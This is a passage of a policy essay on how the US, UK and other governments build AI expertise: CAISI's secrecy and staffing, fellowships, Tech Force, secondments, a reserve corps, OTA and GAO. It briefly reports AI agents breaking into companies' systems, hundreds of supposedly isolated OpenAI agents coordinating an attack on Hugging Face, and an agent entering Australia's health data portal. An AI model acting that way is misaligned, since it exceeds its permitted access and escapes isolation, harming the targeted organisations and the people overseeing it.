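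The pattern suggests that the restriction falls mainly on American models. But even before June, the model evaluations that NIST listed under the CAISI name were of Chinese systems. The joint test with AISI dates from the Biden years. CAISI was already publishing little about the American models it tested, so the public may have lost less information from the halt than the headlines implied.

Outside researchers can check the GLM-5.2 assessment in ways they could not if it were secret. NIST (2026) described its methods in appendices and put error bars on its comparison of Chinese and American models. On its scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had an even chance would then succeed about 91% of the time. A researcher who doubts a model's score can examine the method and run a similar test. Nobody outside government can do that with a classified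 result, and the testers lose the benefit of having outsiders find their mistakes.

CAISI can still consult researchers about methods. In November it opened for public comment a draft guide to evaluating uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Senator Budd's objections

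There is a reasonable security case for keeping some results secret. The reported directive came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose which model to use and which kinds of system to attack before anyone has repaired them. Developers who knew the exact threshold for closer review could also tune a model to score just below it. Some federal officials have even questioned whether the government should have early access to models at all, since foreign spies might target it.

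Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he praised the NSA's expertise and supported securing critical infrastructure (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he objected to shutting out everyone else. He argued that open findings help later researchers and the private organisations that build tests, and that CAISI had earned the trust of leading developers. CAISI's public reports had also warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

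Budd's argument is stronger, mainly because he asks for so little. CAISI could publish its methods, overall scores and uncertainties while withholding working attacks and dangerous biological details. AISI already divides its work roughly this way. The harder problem is who decides what to withhold. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. People will blame an intelligence chief for a leak but hardly ever for research that secrecy prevented, so the director will probably withhold too much.

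### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary testing framework. On 3 August, a White House official said it was complete but did not describe the measures or say how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

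The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House has also kept the framework private, even though it isn't classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies facing the tests knew more about them than independent researchers did. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

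The press reported some details of the plan. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption after a White House meeting with technology companies on 4 August. Anyone can download open-weight models, and NIST had warned in July that people who run them on their own computers can get around the safeguards. There may be a good reason for the exemption, such as sparing small developers a review that adds little, but outside experts cannot assess it without the plan's text.

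Secrecy also makes the translator's work harder. A member of Congress who hears that a model "passed" needs to know how the testers ran the test. A cleared official can ask, but most of the researchers who could judge the answer do not have clearance.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It cited an unnamed White House official, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier. If so, the White House was already becoming involved in April, around the time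 of the Burns episode. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented immediately.

The Associated Press followed with a report on 8 November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) relates that two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and pointed to its new AI task force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned. Some kind of change is likely, since two news organisations reported one and described their sources differently. But neither account cites a published order, and CAISI formally remains part of NIST.

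The arrangement could give researchers more direct access to decision-makers. A finding that once had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department could reach the president's advisers the same day. Supporters told the Associated Press that the arrangement might also bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. In Britain, Leung's two posts gave AISI a similar connection to the prime minister.

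Critics fear that incentives could lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though they are not accusing anyone of having done so. If CAISI found a serious weakness in an American model just before its launch, and the official who received the finding was also responsible for keeping America ahead of China, that official might delay the launch or ask for gentler wording. If CAISI published even a short summary, outsiders could compare it with what the government did. With an informal reporting line and unpublished results, Congress would struggle to find out who had changed what.

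### What a law would protect

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. It had apparently not become law by late November, when NIST was still using the administration's name for the centre.

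A statute would prevent a president or commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI by order. That would make CAISI a safer place to build a career and a more dependable partner for companies. The statute would also give Congress firmer grounds to ask what CAISI had been doing.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but this only sets what Congress may spend. Lawmakers would still have to provide the money each year, and for 2026 they provided up to $10 million. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Obernolte called even $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have put CAISI's budget roughly level with AISI's. He withdrew that amendment, along with another to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire,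 because nobody yet knew the right figures. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher budget but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

Roll Call mentions no duty to publish evaluations, no fixed term for the director and no limit on instructions from the White House. If the legislation contains none of these, it would not have prevented either change of director, the halt on publishing or the informal reporting line. Requiring the institute to release an unclassified summary of each evaluation within a few months would protect its link with researchers more directly than writing its name into law.

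Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would cover CAISI's legal status, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The larger package could help CAISI's legal status get through Congress, but it could also delay it for a centre with unanimous support in committee while Congress debates the much harder question of the states' powers.

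## How do fellowships, secondments and training carry knowledge into government?

Few government offices will ever have the support of an institute like AISI or CAISI. A Senate committee drafting a bill on AI agents may need only one person who understands the subject, but it needs that person within weeks. Governments can get this expertise through fellowships, which place researchers in an office for a fixed term, through secondments, which borrow them from an employer, or by training existing officials. Researchers who come from a laboratory bring current knowledge but take most of it with them when they leave. Training builds knowledge in officials who stay, but a few days of it will not enable an economist to check a red team's results.

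### Placing researchers for a fixed term

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its Science & Technology Policy Fellowships for more than 50 years. Fellows serve for a year in the federal government, according to AAAS's *Program History*. However, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, lists many of its fellows with two-year terms. AAAS coordinates the programme, but partner societies can choose and pay for their own congressional fellows. At the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience reads the applications and interviews the finalists, according to AGU's *Review Process*. Former fellows are well placed to judge whether an excellent scientist would be unhappy in the job.

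The 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The previous class had 281. Federal agencies were losing staff at the time, which may partly explain the drop of almost half. The fellowships cover all of science, but AAAS added a group of places for AI in the legislative branch for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

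TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists only in Congress. Its 2026 cohort has 15 fellows, who took a course on how Congress works before joining members' offices and committees, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026). They advise on AI, cybersecurity, export controls and energy policy. The office decides what its fellow works on, so a fellow with a background in machine learning may spend much of the year on something else. Together, AAAS and TechCongress supply 53 fellows to a Congress of 535 members, or about one for every ten members.

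The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Fellows at agencies can see internal papers but seldom publish. Those at think tanks can publish freely but must guess what officials are worried about.

Some fellowships do not place anyone in government. Fellows in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) 2026 programme on AI safety each develop one policy idea and try to persuade officials to adopt it. They are part-time affiliates of the federation for five months and receive a $5,000 stipend, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. FAS reports that more than 3,700 people applied.

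One of the federation's proposals concerns Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA both helps to set the classified benchmarks for frontier models and decides which models meet them. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would test each model against the benchmarks. The centre would report whether the model exceeded or fell short of each threshold, or whether the result was undetermined, and the NSA's director would still make the decision. The estimated first-year cost is roughly $30 million to $75 million. A fellow outside the NSA can publish such a criticism of the agency, which one inside could hardly do, but has no way to make anyone there read it.

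The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, trains people who may later enter government. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a record 74 people took its full-time, three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programmes went on that year to organisations including the US Senate, AISI and Google DeepMind. Governments and companies therefore recruit from the same small pool.

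### The US Tech Force

The largest placement scheme is the US Tech Force. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one or two years. OPM advertises the jobs, tests the applicants and puts those who pass on shared lists. Agencies then choose from the lists (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026) and pay the recruits from their own budgets.

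US Tech Force recruits enter government through Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. Companies such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services offer training and nominate some of their employees to serve, including managers to lead the teams.

Even so, hiring was slow. By May 2026 the programme had made up to 200 hires, but only ten had started work (Nextgov/FCW, *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026). In November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 500 were at work, half the goal for the first cohort (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). Agencies were not used to hiring from someone else's list, and their personnel offices were confused about which rules applied. An Energy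 Department official complained that recruits took too long to start work after being chosen. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, was temporarily placed on leave after writing that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult.

LawAI had warned about central lists before the delays became public. OPM used a similar method for the Presidential Management Fellows, a programme for graduates that ended in 2025. Over the programme's last ten years, half the finalists on average never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably discouraged hiring. LawAI suggests that OPM have candidates and agencies rank each other and then match them, much as American hospitals and new doctors are matched for training posts. This would help smaller agencies, which few applicants have heard of.

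The government is also hiring into a workforce it had just reduced. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left in 2025, only about 450 of them through layoffs, according to Defense One (2026). Many others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave. Tech Force's 500 recruits replace about one in forty of those who left and have much less experience of how agencies work.

### What remains when the term ends

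Tech Force does not necessarily expect its recruits to stay, and its partner companies promise to consider them for jobs afterwards. The US Digital Corps, an older and smaller programme, places early-career technologists for two years and is meant to lead to a permanent federal job. It chose its 2024 fellows from more than 2,000 applicants, according to the McCourt School's *Georgetown alumni appointed to U.S. Digital Corps for third consecutive year* (2024). *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reports that 87% of the 71 fellows who graduated in July 2026, or about 62 people, continued in full-time government jobs. Kuang directs the programme and has an incentive to publicise a good result, but the figure is easy to check.

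The difference is partly legal. A former fellow who wants a permanent post normally has to compete with the general public. The White House could give Tech Force alumni "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire a qualified person directly. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have it. LawAI recommends making the eligibility last three years, long enough for someone to work in industry and come back with newer knowledge.

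About half of each class of AAAS fellows stays in policy work, a quarter returns to its previous field, and a quarter moves into something new, according to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*. Fellows who return to the laboratory can still be useful to government because they know which questions officials ask and how soon officials need answers, which many researchers never learn.

People who apply for government fellowships are already interested in working in government, so these percentages do not show what the fellowships caused. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a Harvard study of public-sector fellowships, addresses this by comparing the careers of fellows with those of finalists who did not take part, starting from the year the fellowship began. For at least eight years afterwards, fellows were more likely than finalists to work in government, although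 the gap narrowed over time. The finalists had jobs too, but were more likely than fellows to work in universities, consulting or software companies, according to a summary by The People Lab.

This is fairly good evidence that fellowships bring people into government who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Fellows may still have been somewhat stronger candidates than the other finalists, and the study is not about AI. Eight years in government is also not evidence that anyone made better decisions because the fellow was there.

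### Borrowing an expert from an employer

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a US federal agency borrow a specialist from a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit. An official approaches the chosen specialist's employer directly, without an open competition, and the parties sign an agreement covering the work, dates and costs. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The researcher can stay on the university's payroll throughout, and the agency may reimburse all, part or none of the salary.

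Borrowed researchers have an advantage over consultants because they can do the ordinary work of the office. Consultants are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do, as LawAI points out in a separate study of how government could find AI experts in a crisis. Federal conflict-of-interest law still applies to borrowed researchers, so a professor on loan cannot help decide on a grant to their own university.

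The Act's biggest drawback for frontier AI is that it excludes for-profit companies. An agency can borrow a professor who studies a model from the outside but not an engineer who trained it. LawAI suggests that Congress extend the Act to companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would need to be strict enough to stop an engineer who remains on a developer's payroll, and expects to return there, from judging that developer's model or a rival's.

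Tech Force gets around the exclusion by making company staff federal employees. They take unpaid leave from their companies or resign, though a Justice Department memo supports letting managers keep deferred pay, such as shares they will receive later. Nextgov/FCW reports that ethics experts are nervous about this.

In Britain, a secondment to the civil service rests mainly on an agreement between the department, the secondee and their employer, which can be a company. The employer normally continues to pay the salary, and the department reimburses an agreed share. The secondee works under the department's direction and then returns to the employer. This is more flexible than the American law, but it leaves more to the drafters of the agreement, who must specify what the secondee may see and which decisions they must stay out of. A secondment doesn't shorten security clearance, so it would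 not solve AISI's problem with experts who lack years of UK residence.

When a secondment ends, the expert leaves government but often stays in touch with officials there. An official who has shared an office with a researcher for a year can phone them about a new AI model, provided the question isn't classified.

### Teaching the officials already in post

Training reaches people whom fellowships would not place in government. Stanford HAI, for example, runs an AI boot camp for congressional staff, who apply to spend a few days on campus with researchers and then return to their usual work for a member or committee. The course may help them recognise when a witness at a hearing has dodged a question about a test of an AI system, though it does not make them evaluators.

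The Biden administration also tried to train hiring professionals. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) announced a four-month pilot course on how to recruit technologists, and a planned OPM review of the criteria for senior executives to include data and AI literacy. The training matters because hiring managers often cannot tell a strong AI specialist from a weak one, and the other programmes will do little good if they choose badly.

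The need is probably greater in countries with fewer specialists to hire. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that about 13 African countries had introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. It notes that one Nigerian bill calls for risk assessment but doesn't divide risks into levels or include the technical specifications developers would need to follow. If such a bill passed, civil servants would have to supply these details, but many AI experts from these countries have moved abroad for better pay and equipment.

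India offers its civil servants AI courses through iGOT Karmayogi, the government's online training platform. Officials take the courses alongside their normal work and stay in their posts afterwards, so the government keeps what they learn. An online platform can reach far more people than a campus course, but it gives them little chance to argue with a researcher or call one later.

Course organisers could test whether training improves officials' judgement by giving them a realistic case before the course and a similar one afterwards. Enrolment and completion figures don't show this. For example, officials might be told that a model passed 6 of 10 steps in a hazardous task, then asked to list what else they need to know before advising a minister. If 20% ask before the course how novices did without the model, and 60% ask afterwards, they have learned something useful. The test should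 be repeated six months later, because people forget. Some of the gain may also come from having seen a similar question before.

### The AI talent surge of 2023–24

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to bring in AI specialists by several of these routes. The order launched a "National AI Talent Surge", and the Office of Personnel Management let agencies fill some AI jobs without rating and ranking candidates, and appoint people temporarily for up to four years. Applications to the government's technology programmes rose by an average of 288% in the first month.

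The government had made at least 172 hires by the end of March 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Agencies hired more than 150 directly, 21 came as Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior advisers who serve for a year), and one joined the US Digital Service. Agencies other than the Defense Department planned to hire at least 500 more people by September 2025 and reported needing over 350 beyond that. The surge brought in around 250 people in its first year, according to LawAI.

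The new staff did many kinds of work. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force counted lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters as "AI-enabling" staff, along with the data scientists who would build and test models. Some recruits wrote policy on the safe use of AI in government. Others looked for ways to shorten Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans follow their medical care (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). The task force said some would make sure powerful models were safe for the public, but did not say how many.

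Most of the surge's recruits did not stay long. In early 2025, the Trump administration dismissed thousands of employees who were on probation or fixed terms, and many of the recruits were still on probation, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Staff at the US AI Safety Institute had been vulnerable for the same reason. Angelica Quirarte, who helped to hire about 250 AI experts and resigned 23 days into the new administration, told Bennett that about 10% of them (roughly 25 people) remained in April 2025.

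Quirarte's figure is one former official's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with what happened to the Digital Corps. As part of the surge, the Corps planned to bring in 52 AI and AI-enabling fellows by August 2024. Its class that year had about 70 members, and 71 fellows graduated two years later, so the cuts seem to have spared nearly all of them. Either Quirarte was not counting the Digital Corps or the estimate is too low. Either way, people who joined through an established programme with a route to a permanent job seem to have fared much better than those agencies hired directly.

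### Using AI and assessing it

The surge and Tech Force are not programmes that help governments judge frontier risks. OPM describes the aim of Tech Force as "technology modernization", and one of its first projects within OPM was to use data science to find fraud in health insurance for federal employees. This work is useful and may save a good deal of money, but it does not involve assessing whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

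An engineer who installs a model in a benefits office wants to know how it performs for ordinary users. If it reads 99 of 100 forms correctly and a clerk catches the mistake, it may be good enough. Someone assessing frontier risks has to ask what the model will do for a determined attacker who can try thousands of times, so an attack that works once in a hundred attempts is a serious finding. Risk assessors also need access to unreleased models and, in some cases, to classified information about threats.

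The skills overlap, since evaluators need software engineers to build and run their tests. LawAI notes that evaluation and monitoring would fit Tech Force's broad aims, although neither was on its list of example projects. LawAI also argues that including them would attract better applicants, because people can rarely get such experience outside government. If a tenth of the current recruits did this work, that would be 50 people, more than the roughly 40 specialists CAISI's 2026 budget might cover.

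Until then, the headcounts of these programmes are a poor guide to how well a government can assess frontier AI. One Horizon fellow in the right congressional office, or one professor on loan to CAISI, may add more to that task than a hundred engineers who modernise databases.

### A reserve for an AI crisis

Fellowships and secondments run to a timetable, so they may not provide specialists in time for an emergency. FAS recounts that in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. A government facing a larger incident of this kind would need specialists within days.

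LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically adds several months for someone who has never held one, and the highest clearances can take over a year. Only US citizens can get clearances, which rules out many AI researchers working in America. Past drug use may exclude or discourage others. An agency that began recruiting an expert on the first day of a 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409 would usually still be at least two months from hiring them when the preview ended.

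LawAI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps, a pool of experts from companies, universities and non-profits whom the government would vet and clear in advance. Members would keep their normal jobs and train together regularly. In a crisis the government would call them up as special government employees, a legal category for people who serve no more than 130 days in a year. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. LawAI suggests that the corps could be based in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST.

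A reserve would be cheaper than keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll, and its members would stay closer to the latest research than permanent officials can. Governments would still need permanent staff to notice that a crisis has begun, know whom to call and explain what the reservists found to a minister or president who has never met them.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to remove than delays. Many AI experts own shares or options in their employers, and few would sell them to serve for a few weeks. If an OpenAI model caused the emergency, the people who understood it best would work for OpenAI, which would want to keep them at work there. The reserve could still use them to explain how the model works, while members from universities and other organisations judged how dangerous it was and whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough. The government would have to write a rule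 dividing the roles this way before the crisis, when nobody knows which company it will affect.

LawAI also proposes smaller steps. Agencies could keep outside experts on retainer, although new retainer contracts take a long time to set up. They could make more use of interim clearances, which let people start work before the full investigation is over. Political appointees sometimes get clearances in weeks or days, so the usual delay is partly a matter of priority. The easiest step is for each agency to list the AI security experts it already employs and their clearances, which it could do now without a new law.

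## How do legislatures get technical advice of their own?

A congressional fellow works for one office and usually leaves within two years, so a legislature that wants lasting technical advice needs a body of its own. The US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1972 to 1995, and some members have been trying to revive it since. Congress now relies largely on its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), while the British and European parliaments have small technology offices.

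### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s, Congress was paying for large scientific programmes that few of its members could judge. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. In 1972, Representative Charles Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions, records both complaints in its history *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

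AI companies are now another source of self-interested advice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), the companies' lobbyists have been offering members of Congress draft bills. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Before voting for that, a member needs to know whether any test could show, before a model's release, that a risk was imminent. The lobbyist has a stake in the answer, and CAISI's staff, who could give a better one, work for the executive branch.

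### How OTA worked

Congress designed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) so that neither party could control it. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, sat on its board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. Only a committee chair, the board or OTA's director (after consulting the board) could start an assessment, so other members of Congress had to persuade one of them to do it.

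OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143. For a full assessment, staff and outside contractors decided what the study should cover, consulted a panel of experts and stakeholders who disagreed with each other, and sent drafts to reviewers. The final report set out options without recommending one, much like Pielke's honest broker. This could take 18 months or more, though staff gave briefings and testimony along the way. In 23 years OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

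The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a difficult start. By 1977 its first director had resigned, its board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits OTA's recovery to keeping politicians at a distance from its work. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights.

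### The missile defence paper

OTA's independence faced its hardest test in 1984, when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a sceptical paper on missile defence. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote the paper. OTA published it the year after President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles.

Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, and OTA refused the Pentagon's request. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence and that the paper disclosed highly sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory also questioned its accuracy. In 1988, Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on missile defence "pernicious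 and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

Neither set of reviewers settles the argument, since one already doubted missile defence and the other included people whose programme depended on it. But the episode is good evidence of OTA's independence, because the Pentagon had no authority over it and could only make requests. By contrast, when CAISI's staff were told in 2026 to remove the announcement of their testing agreements, it was gone within days.

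### The case against OTA

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, beginning with Congress's own agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on legislative spending, called OTA's service "invaluable" but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' requests. One proposal would have moved OTA's work into the research service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. Congress instead ended the funding, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

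The charge that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work looks weaker in hindsight. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account, says that GAO evaluated existing programmes and the research service gave rapid information, while OTA offered deeper, more technical analysis. Later events support this account. Congress briefly made more use of the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, then returned to about its earlier level. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, and Congress then directed it to build a much larger team. Congress would have had little need for that team if other agencies had already been doing OTA's job.

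Critics had a stronger case that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. OTA's briefings and memoranda helped the committee that had requested the study but were much less useful to everyone else.

OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, but Democrats controlled the House for nearly all of OTA's existence, so Democratic chairs chose many of the questions it studied. A Republican could think each report was fair and still see political bias in the choice of topics.

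The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for a new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and keeps the original's archive, says the office closed because too few members of Congress used it. This fits the usual explanation that Congress wanted to show fiscal discipline. Closing the office saved only $22 million, but few members stood to lose anything by it.

### GAO's technology team

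GAO set up its current science and technology team in 2019 with 49 people and expected to have 175 in 2025, more than OTA's staff cap. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) counts 32 technology assessments since 2019, including six published in 2024. The team also produces two-page "Spotlights" in three months and advises members on draft bills or hearings in as little as 24 hours. It gave more than 90 such consultations in 2024. GAO reported these figures to the committees that fund it, but they suggest it has learned from OTA's problem with demand. It contacts the offices of new members and says it has answered every congressional request on science and technology.

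For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a recent example of a full assessment, GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They found that AI increases the speed and scale of cyberattacks, and that defenders have no widely accepted way to evaluate generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities. The assessment offers 16 policy options, including more environments for testing AI.

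GAO published its assessment of AI for cybersecurity on 20 November. The project list of EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices, gives May as the start date (*Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, 2026), but GAO's acting head had already included it in a list of assessments on 15 April (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). The work therefore took at least seven months, and probably longer.

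GAO can also test AI products itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released two days before the cybersecurity assessment, reported that covert testers had used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. OTA could have done little of this kind of work, because the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities.

The team's future depends on GAO's budget, which has been flat since 2024. In June 2025 Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that a proposed cut would reverse the growth in its technology staff and drive away specialists, according to MeriTalk. Even the 5.9% increase Brown requested for 2027 would leave GAO as a whole with about a tenth fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

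### Technology offices in the UK and EU

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised both Houses since 1989. Its main product is the POSTnote, a four-page briefing that outside experts review before publication. A small permanent staff produces POSTnotes with the help of doctoral students on three-month fellowships, so a POSTnote is closer to a GAO Spotlight than to an OTA assessment. In January 2025, POST published two POSTnotes on AI in mental healthcare.

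The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, still known by its old initials, STOA, consists of members of the parliament, and a small secretariat supports it. It commissions many of its studies from outside researchers, which gives it a wide choice of experts without a large payroll. But it has to find and contract them before a study can begin.

Neither office tests frontier models. POST can explain to a committee how an evaluation works and what the published evidence shows, but it cannot reveal what AISI told ministers in confidence. MPs still have to question the ministers about that.

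### Proposals for a new office

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The Republican, Jay Obernolte, also sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law. Sean Casten, one of the Democrats, explained his support in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) by saying that he feels able to judge energy technologies but does not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity.

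The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work, according to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could staff it for up to a year. This would keep the office's knowledge current, but anyone who began an 18-month assessment would leave before it was finished. Congress had about two months left to pass the bill, and similar bills had failed.

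The bill names no budget. In the most recent request, a letter to House appropriators, Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats endorsed it. The House had approved the same sum in 2019, but the Senate never agreed. Adjusted for inflation, $6 million is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget. It would pay for 24 people at $250,000 each.

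Congress could also reopen OTA without a new statute, because it never repealed the 1972 law. It would need to provide money and appoint a board. The law requires executive agencies to give OTA information on request, and lets the board subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote. A board split evenly between the parties might seldom agree to issue a subpoena, but the possibility would give companies a reason to cooperate.

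The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would establish an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended an office of that name in 2019, alongside stronger teams at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service. Such an office seems a better use of a small budget than a second organisation to write assessments, because GAO already has the staff for long studies and a few well-connected advisers could tell members which expert to call.

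### Can a slow report serve a fast field?

Many decisions about frontier AI come too quickly for a full assessment. Suppose a committee learns of a worrying model at the start of a 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409. An answer within two weeks would arrive in time. A Spotlight would come out two months after the preview ended, and an 18-month assessment might appear after the developer had replaced the model several times.

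Even a quick report can go out of date. In September 2025, GAO published a Spotlight on AI agents that described them as limited to specific purposes. Ten months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Writing the Spotlight in half the time would not have kept it current, because it described what agents could do at the time.

Regular revision works better for information about what current AI models can do. The Congressional Research Service published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) in January and had updated it by 3 February. A technology office could regularly update a short, dated page on model capabilities and refer to it in longer reports instead of repeating the details.

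Other questions change much more slowly. A report on who should be liable for harm caused by an AI agent, or what powers a testing body needs, could take a year and still be useful. Congress also rarely legislates quickly. For 31 years it has been considering whether to restore OTA, which is enough time for about 20 consecutive 18-month assessments.

A slow and thorough study is also the right way to check the executive's own experts. GAO already audits national security programmes, and could compare what CAISI's testers found in a model with what officials told Congress and what they did next. GAO's findings would not go out of date when a new model was released.

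## How do expert panels assess frontier risks for many governments at once?

A GAO report serves one legislature, and AISI's confidential findings go to one government and a few allies. Most countries have no body like GAO or AISI. In an expert panel, a group of scientists reviews the evidence once and publishes an assessment for everyone. Three panels now do this for frontier AI. One advises the *International AI Safety Report*, another belongs to the United Nations, and a third works for the European Union's AI regulator. Governments can ignore the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report, but a warning from the EU's panel can lead to an investigation of a company.

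### The International AI Safety Report

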